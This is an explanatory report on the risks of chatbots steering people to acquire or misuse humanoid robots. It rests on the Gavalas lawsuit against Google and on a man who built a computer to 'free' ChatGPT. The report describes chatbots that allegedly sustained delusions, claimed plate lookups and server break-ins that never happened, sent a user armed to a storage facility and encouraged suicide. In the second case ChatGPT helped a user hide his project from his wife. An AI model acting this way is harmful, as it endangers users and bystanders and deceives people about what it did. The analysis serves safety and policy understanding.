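# Humanoid and consumer robots as targets of AI-mediated social engineering

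## What the threat is and what a modern robot contains

Social engineering means deceiving or manipulating a person into acting against their own or other people's interests, instead of breaking a technical defence. For example, a caller might pose as a bank clerk and talk a customer into reading out a password, rather than guess it with software. Until recently, any long deception needed a person to carry on the conversation. A language model, an AI system trained on text to produce text, can now do this for weeks, and with a great many people at once.

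Humanoid robots, machines shaped roughly like a person, have become consumer goods. They have limbs, cameras, microphones and an internet connection, and the cheapest cost less than many used cars. Someone misled by a language model might buy or steal one, change its software, or connect it to a model that controls its movements. If a language model already controls the robot, an outsider could manipulate the model into causing harm. One method is prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in what a language model reads, hears or sees so that it follows them as if its user had given them.

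### Who deceives whom

In the most familiar arrangement, a criminal who has planned a fraud and picked a victim uses a language model to write the messages or speak on the phone. The victim did not choose to talk to a model and may never learn that one was used.

A chatbot can also mislead its user without anyone planning it, including the company that runs it. The user starts the conversation and returns to it day after day, and the replies build up a story in which some action starts to seem necessary. Advice about fraud is little help here, because no stranger contacts the user.

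An agent is a language model that carries out tasks in many steps using tools such as a browser, a payment account or a robot's controls. Some steps require a person to do something physical, such as sign for a parcel or press a button on a machine. An agent can get someone to do this by asking or paying, which is harmless in itself, or by lying about the purpose. The person who assigned the task may not have asked for the lie and may not know about it.

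Of these, only chatbots misleading their own users have led to published cases involving a robot or other hardware. A lawsuit alleges that a chatbot sent a man after a humanoid robot near Miami, and press reports describe people who bought hardware hoping to free a chatbot. There appear to be no public cases of a criminal using a language model to gain access to someone's robot, or of an agent recruiting people to obtain or alter one. The closest evidence for agents comes from experiments.

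That gap may not be very reassuring. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) quoted an earlier survey of 89 studies that reported no known major public cyberattack on a humanoid. It also called the market for humanoids at the time "almost entirely hypothetical". There were few humanoids to attack then, but that has changed quickly.

### Five steps from conversation to harm

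A case of this kind runs through some or all of these steps:

1. Persuasion. Over one conversation or hundreds, the person comes to accept a reason for acting.
2. Acquisition. The person gets hold of a robot, by purchase or by theft.
3. Connection. The robot joins a network and accepts commands from a phone, a computer or a language model.
4. Modification. Someone changes the robot's software or hardware, usually to remove a limit that the maker set.
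5. Use. The robot moves, watches, listens or carries something for whoever now controls it.

A case can stop at any point, and a person who already has a robot at home skips acquisition. Modification is often unnecessary too, because some makers sell robots that customers may program themselves, and a language model can take control of such a robot through the programming access the maker provides.

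### What people can buy in late 2026

The research firm Omdia put worldwide humanoid shipments in 2025 at more than 13,000 (Fortune, 2026). Counterpoint Research (2026) counted over 22,000 in the first half of 2026, and its newest figure, reported in DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026), is more than 38,000 for the first nine months. But a Chinese industry committee put shipments from China alone at over 40,000 in the first half, according to Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026). The two counts can hardly cover the same machines, so any statement about how many humanoids exist is uncertain by a factor of about two.

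Few humanoids are in homes today. They are more likely to be in laboratories or at rental companies. More than 60% of those in Counterpoint Research's half-year count went to entertainment and performance, or to research and the production of training data.

The R1, made by the Chinese company Unitree, is one of the cheaper models. In June 2026 Unitree cut its starting price from 39,900 yuan to 29,900 yuan, about $4,300, and began offering immediate delivery, according to Xinhua's *Unitree makes humanoid robots more affordable* (2026). The R1 processes speech and images, and buyers can develop their own software for it. Separate sales figures for the R1 are hard to find. Unitree shipped more than 7,000 humanoids of all models in the first half of the year, according to Counterpoint Research, and most were the G1, which is popular with universities.

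UBTECH, also Chinese, presented the U1 on June 30, 2026 as its first full-sized humanoid for consumers. Prices start at 119,800 yuan (roughly $17,400), according to TMTPost's *订单排到2027年，谁在支撑人形机器人的“量产元年”？*. TechNode's *UBTECH unveils consumer humanoid robot U1* (2026) reports that the company claimed 11,000 orders before it had delivered any robots. UBTECH's home brand is aimed partly at emotional companionship. One sceptic quoted by TMTPost dismissed the U1 as an expensive "cyber chat companion", but a companion chatbot with a body is close to what UBTECH is selling.

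The American company 1X has priced NEO, a robot for household chores, at $20,000. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) announced a $499 monthly subscription as an alternative and promised the first deliveries in 2026, mainly in the United States. OODA Loop, a technology news site, later reported a plan to deliver by December. It is unclear whether any paying household had received a NEO by the start of that month.

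### The body, the senses and the computer

Together, the G1 and NEO show most of what a current robot contains. Mayoral-Vilches, who works for the robot security firm Alias Robotics, took a G1 apart and examined its software while it ran. The main source for NEO is the maker's product page, which is good evidence of which parts are inside but weaker evidence of how well they perform.

Motors move the robot's joints. Engineers call each separate way a joint can move a "degree of freedom", and the G1 has 43. The figures in 1X's *NEO* add up to 75 for the NEO robot, including 44 in its two hands. NEO is 5 feet 6 inches tall, weighs 66 pounds and can carry 55 pounds.

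A moving body's energy is half its mass times the square of its speed, so those figures give some idea of how hard a robot could hit someone. In *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, a survey of security research on four-legged robots, Sabouri (2026) calculated that a 50-kilogram machine moving at 3 metres per second carries 225 joules, which he judged enough to cause a severe injury. NEO weighs about 30 kilograms. It carries only about 29 joules at its normal walking speed of 1.4 metres per second, but around 575 at the top running speed that 1X lists, 6.2 metres per second. NEO's soft padding would spread the force of a collision, and 1X could prevent the robot from running indoors, but that would be a software limit, which someone who modified the software could remove.

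NEO has two wide-angle cameras and four microphones. The G1 has microphones and a depth camera, which measures distance as well as recording a picture. Either robot can therefore record a home or workplace while standing still.

The G1's main circuit board sits behind a cover on its chest and holds an eight-core processor, memory, storage and a module for Wi-Fi and Bluetooth. NEO's computer is an Nvidia Jetson Thor, built for running AI models on board a robot. The G1 runs Linux, as many servers do. When it starts, one master program launches the others in a fixed order, beginning with networking and software updates, then the programs that prepare the hardware, and finally those for balance, walking, speech and chat. In Mayoral-Vilches's measurements, the walking controller used the most processing power and the voice program used the most memory, over a gigabyte. He describes robots as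 networks of networks. Inside the machine, an instruction to move is a message from one program to another, and the motors respond in the same way whether a person or a language model caused that message.

### Firmware, and who is in charge of the machine

Firmware is the built-in software that starts a device and runs its hardware. In a robot, it may contain the limits on speed and force and the rules for whose commands the robot obeys. Manufacturers occasionally replace it with updates sent over the internet.

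To keep strangers from doing the same, a maker can sign its firmware. The maker uses a secret key to add a cryptographic mark to each approved version, and the robot checks the mark before installing or starting the software. If someone has altered even one character, the check fails and the robot can refuse that version. This works only if the robot performs the check before any other software runs.

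Jailbroken firmware is firmware that the owner or someone else has altered to remove limits the maker set. People do this for ordinary reasons, such as keeping a machine working after its maker has stopped supporting it. Jailbreaking a language model, by contrast, means getting the model to break its rules, and doesn't change the robot's firmware.

Root access is full control of a device's computer. The term comes from Linux and related operating systems, where the account with full control is called "root". A person with root access can read every file, start or stop any program and, on many devices, switch off protections that would stop an ordinary user. An owner may have good reasons to want it, but an intruder who has it can do whatever the computer can do, including sending those messages to the motors.

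Account binding ties a robot to one owner's account so that nobody else can set it up or command it. Many phones have a similar lock, which prevents a thief from setting up a stolen phone as new without the owner's password. Account binding acts after someone acquires the robot and before they connect it. It does little against social engineering of the owner, who has the password and can be talked into using it.

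### Links to the outside

A new robot typically joins the home Wi-Fi through the owner's phone, which finds the robot over Bluetooth and sends it the network details. The phone app then serves as the remote control. The G1's app can reach the robot over Bluetooth or through an internet link that carries video and commands. NEO has Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and 5G. With a working mobile connection, a robot stays online even if somebody unplugs the router.

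The maker's cloud servers sit behind the app. They relay commands, deliver updates and collect telemetry, which is data the robot sends about its state and use. Mayoral-Vilches found that the G1 kept telemetry connections open all the time without the user's explicit consent. The G1 also has published security flaws. Telemetry may, however, be the only record of what a robot did after someone took it over.

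People can also control these robots remotely. Sabouri describes three methods for four-legged robots: a handheld controller or tablet, a virtual-reality headset that shows the operator what the robot's cameras see, and a web page that routes everything through the maker's servers. NEO's owner can pilot it from anywhere with the app and a headset, and can also book a session in which a 1X employee, called an "Expert", guides the robot through a chore it has not learned. eWeek's *1X's $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026* describes the first wave of NEOs as partly under remote control. *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), in the Russian magazine Компьютерра, says more bluntly that the machine on sale works under an operator in a headset.

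A person standing in front of a robot often cannot tell who or what is controlling it. If a human operator makes the robot wave, someone who already believes that a chatbot is trying to reach them through a machine could take the wave as proof of that belief.

### Where the AI runs

A robot's AI models can run on its own computer or on a remote server. NEO uses one model, Redwood, for movement and chores, and a language model for conversation. 1X calls the language model "built-in", which does not establish where it runs. eWeek describes NEO's AI as a mixture of OpenAI's models and 1X's own. Mayoral-Vilches observed the G1's chat program exchanging data with an outside server, so at least part of the conversation seems to be processed in the cloud.

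Anyone with suitable hardware can run an AI model if they have a copy of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Companies publish the weights of some models, called open-weight models, for anyone to download, but they keep the weights of most leading chatbots on their own servers.

A misled user who buys a robot or a powerful computer for a chatbot to escape to cannot move the chatbot there without its weights. The user could install an open-weight model on the new machine, but that would be a different model, even if it had the same name. It is more realistic that somebody links the chatbot to a robot, which would let the model send the robot commands while still running on its company's server.

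### How far to trust each kind of source

A court complaint is one side's account, written to win the case, and no judge or jury has tested it when it becomes public. Quotations from chat logs deserve more trust than the story around them, because the company being sued usually has the full logs and can point out distortions. Even a complete log doesn't establish whether the person would have acted without the chatbot.

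Press interviews depend on people's memories and on who was willing to talk. People who are still in a delusion mostly do not describe it to reporters, so published stories tend to be about people who have recovered. Interviews are much more useful when the reporter has also read the conversations.

The facts of a laboratory demonstration are rarely in dispute, because researchers chose the conditions and recorded what happened. But a success rate measured in the laboratory may not hold in ordinary life, and Sabouri warns against applying the rates in his own survey that way.

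A vulnerability report is a researcher's account of a security flaw in a particular product. Many such flaws receive a public catalogue number called a CVE, and some companies pay researchers a "bug bounty" for reporting flaws to them. A report is strong evidence only that a particular version of the product had the flaw. Other people with the same machine can often check this, though not always completely. Mayoral-Vilches, for instance, withheld his method of first getting into the G1 for safety reasons. Since he also works for a robot security company, independent confirmation would be useful.

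Sabouri puts CVE notices and manufacturers' documents in the lowest of his three grades of evidence because they haven't been independently validated. Only 15 of his roughly 130 sources earned the top grade, which is for peer-reviewed work tested on four-legged robots. The low grade seems too harsh for CVE notices as evidence that a flaw existed, at least where the manufacturer has confirmed the flaw in its own product. But they are weak evidence that anyone has used the flaw against an owner, so the grade is fair in that respect, since a flaw can be listed for years without being used to harm anyone.

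## The Gavalas case: a chatbot sends a man after a humanoid robot

On March 4, 2026, Joel Gavalas sued Google and its parent company, Alphabet, over the death of his son Jonathan, a 36-year-old from Jupiter, Florida. He alleges that Google's chatbot, Gemini, drew his son into a delusion within about seven weeks, sent him twice to a storage facility near Miami International Airport to get a body for the chatbot, and then encouraged him to kill himself. Jonathan Gavalas died on October 2, 2025. The case is Gavalas v. Google, number 5:26-cv-01849, in the federal court for the Northern District of California. It appears to be the first wrongful-death suit to cite Gemini, according to *Gemini Said They Could Only Be Together if He Killed Himself* (Jargon, 2026). Families had already sued OpenAI and Character.AI over other deaths.

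Most of what the public knows comes from the complaint, which quotes selected excerpts from the chats. The Miami Herald's *Lawsuit*, the fullest dated account of the complaint, notes that the complaint provides neither full transcripts nor the context of the conversations. Joel Gavalas found the chat logs, 2,000 pages when printed, on his son's computer about two weeks after the death. Jargon, of the Wall Street Journal, reviewed transcripts as well as the complaint, so her report partially checks the lawyers' selection, and in a few places it helps Google.

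### From shopping advice to a marriage

Gavalas ran the daily operations of his father's debt-relief company. By the summer of 2025 his marriage was ending. Police had arrested him in January on a domestic violence charge, to which he pleaded not guilty, and county records show that the mortgage payments had stopped. His father told Jargon that his son had no known mental-health problems.

Gavalas first used Gemini for shopping, travel plans, writing and video games, and also told it about the trouble with his wife. On August 12 he turned on Gemini Live, a voice mode that responds to emotion in the user's voice, and that night he told it that it was "way too real". The next day Google gave Gemini memory that carried over between conversations. Two days later, he upgraded to a $250-a-month plan to use Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's most advanced model at the time.

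His father's lawyers blame these features for what followed, and there is some support for this. In *Our Bond Is the Only Thing That's Real* (Chow, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy group, says that a chatbot's guardrails seem to weaken as conversations get longer. Jargon mentions researchers in Germany and Denmark who suspect that voice makes it harder to distinguish a chatbot from a person, though so far that is a theory. Voice, memory and the new model all arrived within four days, in the middle of a divorce, so nobody can tell from the dates alone which of them mattered, or whether any did.

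The lawyers allege that after the upgrade, Gemini took on a persona that Gavalas "had never requested or initiated". According to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*, the complaint says Gemini wrote as though it could influence real events, such as by deflecting asteroids from the Earth. It called him its husband and its king. Jargon reports that Gavalas chose the persona's name, Xia.

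Who started the fiction matters because Google describes the conversations as fantasy role-play, which people normally set up on purpose. Both accounts could be true, since Gavalas could have named the character without asking for one that insisted it was conscious. The messages from the days around the upgrade would probably show who started the fiction, but the published excerpts do not.

During September, Gavalas's romantic conversations with Gemini turned conspiratorial. He came to believe that the chatbot was conscious and trapped in a warehouse near Miami's airport, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune. Gemini allegedly told him that federal agents were watching him, that his father worked for a foreign intelligence service and that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was responsible for his pain. It also allegedly urged him to buy weapons illegally and offered to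 find him a dealer. Late that month he abruptly quit the family company and "went dark", his father said.

### Two trips to Miami

The first mission came on September 29. Gemini had told Gavalas that a humanoid robot was arriving by air from the United Kingdom and that a truck would bring it to a storage facility near the airport. He drove about 90 minutes there with knives and tactical gear. The complaint alleges that he had instructions to intercept the truck and stage a "catastrophic accident" that would leave no witnesses.

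No truck came, and Gavalas drove home. Peter Beck, who covered the case for the court-reporting newsletter Court Watch, writes that when Gavalas reported the truck's absence, Gemini called off the mission and told him that the Department of Homeland Security had detected him.

On October 1, Gemini sent him back to the same facility, telling him that its body was now a medical mannequin inside and giving him a door code. When the code did not work, Gemini told him that the mission had been compromised and that he should withdraw. It then presented his death as the only way left for them to be together, according to the complaint, and he died the next day.

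The published evidence for the trips is weaker than the headlines suggest. Jargon writes only that Gavalas told the bot he had gone to the location, and the main news reports don't mention camera footage, phone location records or a witness. There is no particular reason to doubt that he went, and his father's lawyers may have such records, but for now the public account of what happened at the facility seems to be based largely on his own messages.

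The complaint also claims that only the truck's absence "prevented mass casualties", as quoted in TechYes' *Google gemini ai wrongful death lawsuit* (2026). This is partly persuasive. Gemini had made up the delivery, but a storage facility near a cargo hub has real trucks and drivers, and an armed man waiting there could have mistaken one of the trucks for his target and easily killed somebody. Mass casualties are less plausible on the published facts, because the lawyers describe a plan for an explosive collision but the reports mention no weapons except knives.

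### Was the robot to be taken or destroyed?

News reports disagree about whether Gavalas meant to destroy the robot or take it. Chow, writing in Time, describes the first mission as an attempt to destroy a robot and the second as an attempt to steal the mannequin. The Miami Herald reports that Gavalas set out to seize a synthetic body for the chatbot to inhabit, and 9to5Google likewise describes the robot as a "vessel" that he meant to retrieve.

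The passage of the complaint that TechYes quotes calls for the "complete destruction of the transport vehicle" along with digital records and witnesses, but doesn't mention the robot. Gavalas was most likely meant to take the robot and then destroy the truck, since destroying the robot would have defeated the purpose of the trip. But the lawyers left words out of the middle of the quotation, and Enterprise AI World's *Google Gemini Faces First Wrongful Death Lawsuit* quotes him as willing to destroy the truck's cargo too. It remains unclear whether the robot was to be destroyed, and the chatbot's story may simply have been inconsistent.

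Gizmodo also reports that the chatbot allegedly told Gavalas to steal Atlas, a humanoid made by the American company Boston Dynamics. It isn't clear whether this was a separate mission or another description of the robot on the truck.

### Why he could believe it

Much of the story was true. The storage facility existed at the address Gemini gave, and the companies it named were real. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Jargon that if there had been no building there, this "could have tipped him off". Gavalas had also been using Gemini to plan travel, and it presumably gave him real addresses routinely. He had little reason to expect it to be wrong about what was inside a building it had located correctly.

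Gemini also claimed to have taken actions it had not. When Gavalas sent it a photograph of an SUV's licence plate, it replied that it was checking the plate, and then that the vehicle belonged to the agents following him. IBTimes UK calls this a fabricated database lookup. Gemini also falsely claimed to have broken into a government file server. Chatbots can now search the web and use other tools, and a user often has no easy way to tell whether a search the chatbot reports actually happened.

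When events contradicted the story, Gemini explained them in a way that fit it. The truck's failure to arrive was good evidence that there had never been a truck, but because Gemini blamed the agents, Gavalas could take the truck's absence as evidence that the agents were real. The door code gave him a second chance to notice that something was wrong, and Gemini explained that away too.

According to the complaint, he asked Gemini in August whether they were in a role-play. Gemini said they were not and called his question a "classic dissociation response". If the quotation is fair, this was probably the most damaging reply in the published excerpts, because it treated a sensible question as a symptom.

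But Jargon also found several places in the transcripts where Gemini reminded him that it was a large language model taking part in a fiction, and then the scenario resumed. Such reminders probably couldn't do much good by then, because a man who thinks a company is holding a conscious being captive may well read "I am only a language model" as something the company forces it to say.

### What the robot's maker, the carrier and the storage firm could have seen

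Gavalas completed only one of the five steps from conversation to harm, persuasion. He tried twice to acquire a robot and failed both times, and he never reached connection, modification or use. A stolen robot could not have held the chatbot anyway, because he did not have Gemini's weights. A man who built a computer to house ChatGPT also lacked the model's weights.

A robot maker can refuse a sale, lock an account or use telemetry to detect a robot in the wrong place, but this case involved no sale, account or robot. The maker could have learned of the plan only if Gavalas had contacted it, perhaps to ask about a delivery, and no report mentions that he did. The airline and the trucking company were in the same position because they had no shipment to protect. If he had phoned to ask about one, the clerk would have heard an odd enquiry about a package that wasn't in the system, and such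 enquiries must be fairly common.

The storage firm had a better chance of noticing something wrong. A man in tactical gear came to its premises on September 29, and two days later he tried a code that did not open the door. Cameras may have recorded him, and an electronic lock may have logged the attempt. But customers mistype codes every day, and anyone who became suspicious would have thought of burglary. The published reports don't mention whether staff noticed him.

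Other people saw parts of it. In September prosecutors agreed to drop the domestic violence case if he met certain conditions, including having no access to weapons. On September 19 police stopped him and cited him for driving on a licence that had expired more than six months earlier. His father remembered him saying that Gemini had convinced him AI could be real, which seemed odd but not alarming. None of them knew about the robot. Google's computers had processed every message, though no one at Google had necessarily read them.

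### The 38 flags

According to the complaint, Google's systems attached 38 "sensitive query" flags to Gavalas's account in five weeks for messages about self-harm and violence. His father's lawyers allege that Google did nothing in response and never restricted or closed the account, even after he uploaded photographs of knives and a video of himself crying and declaring his love for the chatbot.

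The number is striking, but it's hard to interpret without knowing what a flag does. A flag might send a conversation to a human reviewer, or it might only be an automatic label that makes the chatbot display a crisis line, in which case employees may never have seen the conversation. The published reports leave this unclear, and they don't include how many flags an ordinary account collects, though a crime novelist's account could plausibly collect quite a few.

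The two sides may also be counting some of the same events. Google says Gemini referred Gavalas to a crisis hotline "many times". If a flag triggers a referral, then some of the 38 warnings that his father's lawyers say were ignored would be cases where Google says its safeguards worked. The lawyers could still argue that after a measure fails 20 times, Google needs to replace it with a stronger one. The flagged messages and Gemini's replies would show how much the two counts overlap, and Google can presumably produce both.

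### Google's account

Google's *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit* offers sympathy to the family and says Google designed Gemini not to encourage real-world violence or suggest self-harm. It says the company works with medical and mental-health professionals on safeguards, and that its models "generally perform well" in such conversations but are not perfect. According to the statement, Gemini made clear to Gavalas that it was an AI and repeatedly referred him to a crisis hotline. A spokesperson told Chow that the conversations were part of a lengthy fantasy role-play.

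In its motion to dismiss the case, which Beck summarises, Google wrote that Gemini referred Gavalas to a crisis line when he showed signs of distress, including during one of their last exchanges. At one point Gemini tried to end the conversation for his safety, and he replied that it had misinterpreted him.

Jargon's reading of the transcripts supports much of this. She found the reminders that Gemini was a language model, the attempts to end the conversation, and a couple of moments in the final conversation when it told him to seek help. According to the Miami Herald, the lawyers allege in the complaint that Gemini offered no help when he wrote that he was afraid to die. They may mean only its reply to that message, but if they mean the whole conversation, the transcripts contradict them.

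The same transcripts also count against Google, because Jargon found that Gemini had been urging Gavalas on earlier on the day of that final conversation. A count of referrals leaves out what the chatbot wrote between them, and a person who gets a hotline number and encouragement from the same source on the same day has not received clear advice. Google's role-play argument is also incomplete. It explains why a model might produce such text, since models are good at continuing a fiction, but it doesn't explain why Gemini kept going once Gavalas was driving to real places with knives.

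### The arguments in court

The complaint alleges defective design, failure to warn and negligence, according to *Google sued for Gemini’s alleged role in wrongful death of Jonathan Gavalas* (2026), a post on Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI lawsuits. The alleged defect is that Google tuned Gemini to follow instructions and stay in character at the expense of safety. Joel Gavalas is seeking a jury trial and damages.

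A motion to dismiss is a request for the judge to end a case before the two sides exchange evidence. The judge generally assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides whether they would give the plaintiff a legal claim. A ruling either way would therefore not establish what Gemini did to Gavalas.

Google's main legal argument rests on the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech. The Gavalas family's lawyers answered in their June 2026 brief opposing dismissal that Gemini's outputs "are not speech at all", according to MLex's *Google can't hide behind First Amendment in suicide case, US plaintiffs argue* (2026). The lawyers argued that a company is liable for a dangerously designed product that imitates human language, as it would be for any other product.

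In its July reply, Google argued that nobody can bring an injury claim over a hazard that consists of words and ideas, or over "editorial judgments" about when Gemini should refuse to respond, according to MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US case* (2026). It also argued that the First Amendment protects more than speakers, and so stops the government from censoring the use of expressive tools such as Gemini. No ruling on the motion to dismiss appears to have been published as of early December 2026.

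The closest precedent favours the family. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of a suit over a teenager's death against Character Technologies, which makes the chatbot app Character.AI. Google was also a defendant. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) called the ruling the first of its kind. The judge wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that a language model's output is speech. FIRE, a free-speech advocacy group, objects in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that her analysis was cursory and that the First Amendment must protect AI output as it protects expression made with any other tool. The objection has some force. The judge left the speech question open, the user in that case was a minor, and a Florida trial court's decision doesn't bind a judge in California. Google has since settled lawsuits over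 Character.AI.

In July 2026, a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck continue a defamation suit over false accusations from Bard, Gemini's predecessor (Claims Journal, 2026). The ruling suggests that a company can face a trial over its chatbot's false statements, but it is of limited help in the Gavalas case. Defamation law concerns damage to the reputation of the person a statement describes, whereas Gavalas was the user. It also treats the offending text as a statement, which is hard to reconcile with the argument that chatbot output isn't speech.

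### Does a chatbot maker have a duty to step in?

Negligence requires a duty of care, and courts haven't settled whether a chatbot company owes one in a case like this. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told the Miami Herald that no common-law rulings set out how developers should design chatbots, warn customers or react to troubling conversations. She said a court will eventually have to decide whether companies like Google owe users a duty "to raise a flag". In Gavalas's case the flags allegedly already existed, so the remaining issue is what Google had to do about them.

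This part of the complaint may depend least on whether Gemini's words are speech, since it concerns what Google did with a warning inside its own systems. Google could answer that cutting off a user is just another decision about when Gemini should respond. That answer is weaker for a human review, because a review doesn't censor anything.

There are good reasons for a duty. Only Google had access to the whole story, and if the complaint is right, its software had already flagged the worrying messages. The danger also extended beyond the user to any driver who happened to pull in. It is less clear whether Google should have foreseen that danger. Joseph Miller, who directs the campaign group PauseAI UK, told Chow that Google did not test Gemini 2.5 for manipulation or psychosis. But he also said it is extremely difficult to test whether a model will spontaneously talk people into delusions,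 and that difficulty makes the omission easier to excuse.

The reasons against are mostly about scale and error. Many people write violent fiction with chatbots, or talk to them about despair, and would be appalled if a stranger read the conversation or the police came to the door. Users can also mislead the safeguards. According to Google, when Gemini tried to stop, Gavalas told it that it had misread him. Accepting such corrections lets a person in danger switch off the protection, but a chatbot that never accepts them will be useless to many people it really has misread.

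Some responses avoid most of this difficulty because they don't require an employee to read anything. A company could make its model drop a persona for good once the user sincerely asks whether the story is real. It could stop the model from supplying real addresses for a plot that involves weapons. It could also close a conversation after repeated warnings and prevent the model from resuming the same story from memory. A duty to take these steps seems easier to defend than a duty to call the police. On the published facts, the steps might have prevented the trips to Miami, but it is impossible to know whether they would have saved Gavalas's life.

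Legislators have so far concentrated on suicide. California now requires chatbot operators to have a protocol for preventing suicidal content, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. The article also describes the AI LEAD Act, a bill by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley that would apply product liability law to AI systems and let victims sue developers. KQED's *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount* reports that Google has redesigned its "Help is available" feature, which directs users to a hotline when a conversation points to a possible crisis. This might help someone in the state Gavalas was in on October 2, but a feature that looks for signs of suicide or self-harm could easily miss his September 29 conversation about a truck and a robot.

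## People who bought hardware to free a chatbot

Around June 2025, roughly three months before Gavalas drove to Miami, a married father in upstate New York who works in technology spent about $900 on a computer to house ChatGPT. He believed that the chatbot was conscious and that he had to get it away from its maker, OpenAI. Reporters call him by his middle name, James, to protect his privacy. Unlike Gavalas, James acquired a machine and set it up.

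CNN and NPR both interviewed James. Gold's CNN article, *They thought they were making technological breakthroughs. It was an AI-sparked delusion* (2025), also draws on chat logs he shared. NPR's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) adds a later interview. The accounts agree on nearly everything, and the "nearly $1,000" in one and the $900 in the other evidently refer to the same purchase. Gold writes that the experience lasted nine weeks, but it isn't clear whether that period began with the first strange conversations in May or when James became convinced.

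### How James came to believe it

James had used ChatGPT since its release, mostly as a search engine. In May he began doing thought experiments with it about the nature and future of AI. He told Gold that he takes a low-dose antidepressant and has no history of psychosis or delusions.

James was already wondering whether an AI could be sentient when a change to ChatGPT's memory seems to have convinced him that he had to free it. He had been giving the chatbot files of their old chats so that it could pick up where they had left off, and around June he noticed that it remembered without them. He didn't know that OpenAI had expanded its memory. "I need to get you out of here," he remembers thinking. A clear notice about the new feature might have prevented this, although someone in that frame of mind could probably have found another sign of sentience.

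James named the chatbot "Eu", from "eunoia", a word for beautiful thinking. ChatGPT had used the word one day, and James had asked what it meant. When he asked for its favourite word some days later, it answered "eunoia". If ChatGPT was drawing on their earlier conversations, it may have given that answer because James had shown interest in the word, rather than from any taste of its own.

### The chatbot's help, and the story for his wife

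ChatGPT told James what to buy and where. He then copied its commands and scripts into a Linux computer, and he says the chatbot coached him "every step of the way". Gold doesn't mention how much of the code James checked. An owner who pastes in a chatbot's commands without reading them gives it much the same power over the machine as a direct software connection would, though the process is slower.

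From the published evidence, James appears to have come up with the cover story himself. He told his wife that he was building something like Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. ChatGPT praised this as "disarming", suggested how he might put it, and added that "it buys us time". Even if the chatbot only improved a lie he had already told, that is serious, because his wife was the person best placed to object to what he was doing in the basement.

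NPR reports instead that James was hiding the project from OpenAI, which he feared would shut the chatbot down if it found out. Both accounts could well be true, but he could not have kept the project secret from OpenAI, because every message in which he and ChatGPT planned the escape passed through the company's servers. A technology worker like James would normally have realized this at once.

### How the belief ended

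James admits that the finished computer was "very slightly cool". It was nothing like the conscious companion he had imagined, but the disappointment doesn't seem to have changed his mind. According to NPR, he was still convinced that he had to rescue the chatbot when he came across a New York Times article about Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Toronto. ChatGPT had persuaded Brooks that he had invented a new kind of mathematics and found a security flaw so serious that he had to warn governments. James recognised his own experience within a few paragraphs.

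James sent the article to friends, who had known he was excited about an AI project but not how far it had gone. They wrote back with sympathy. He is now a moderator of the Human Line, a support group of about 200 people that Brooks helped found.

Brooks had repeatedly asked ChatGPT for what he called reality checks, and it kept telling him that the discovery was real. He gave up the belief after putting the same claims to Gemini, which eventually told him that they were impossible. A few months later, Gemini allegedly sustained Gavalas's delusion. Which company's chatbot Brooks turned to may therefore have mattered less than starting a conversation without weeks of the story already in it. In both men's cases, the correction came from outside the conversation.

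### What a person can and cannot host at home

James's plan could not have worked because he had no copy of ChatGPT's weights and could not get one from the chatbot. A language model uses its weights to calculate each word, but it can't output the weights themselves in a conversation.

His $900 computer would almost certainly have been too small as well, although OpenAI has not published the size of the model James was talking to. A model needs memory roughly equal to the number of its weights multiplied by the size of each one. A model with 27 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, needs 54 gigabytes. Compressing each weight to 4 bits reduces that to 13.5 gigabytes, which fits on a good gaming graphics card, with some loss of quality. A model with a trillion weights needs 500 gigabytes even at 4 bits.

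He could have installed an open-weight model instead, or written a program that sent his messages to OpenAI and displayed the replies. Such a program might make it seem that ChatGPT was running in the basement, even though all of its computation still happened in a data centre.

People have also tried to preserve chatbots by moving text between conversations or models. The AI researcher Adele Lopez described the practice in September 2025 in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*. She uses "persona" for a character that a model plays consistently, and "spore" for a collection of text that defines one persona well enough to bring it back in a new conversation or on another company's model. A commenter on her post who had been through a months-long episode reported that a short text produced the same persona in models from several companies, but that models that reason at length before answering tended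 to drop it.

Lopez thinks that the persona has the goals and that the model underneath is only its "substrate". If she is right, James could have saved something of Eu by giving transcripts of their conversations to an open-weight model. But the result would have been a copy running on a weaker model, and the supposed prisoner would have remained at OpenAI.

If the chatbot already runs on an open-weight model, a user with large enough hardware can download exactly the same model. The developer can't retire that copy or cut off access to it by closing an account. The copy also lacks any safeguards that run on the company's servers, such as the flags in the Gavalas case, and its owner can train it further until it stops refusing requests. But downloading the model doesn't free the chatbot, because the original keeps running where it was.

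Hosting an AI assistant at home is a fairly ordinary hobby, so James's cover story was believable. New Atlas' *Domesticating AI* describes how its writer gradually replaced Alexa with a system in a home server rack that remembers conversations and controls the house, though the writer still considers it a project for tinkerers. A seller or relative can't learn much from the purchase alone, because hobbyists and people trying to free a chatbot buy the same equipment.

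### Lopez's study of personas that spread

Lopez had set out to learn what chatbots were doing with users who had become psychotic. She spent most of a month searching by hand through hundreds or possibly thousands of Reddit accounts, and a few other websites, tracing how each account's posts changed over time. She avoided using AI in case it sabotaged the results. She found only a few full transcripts, so most of her evidence is what users chose to post in public.

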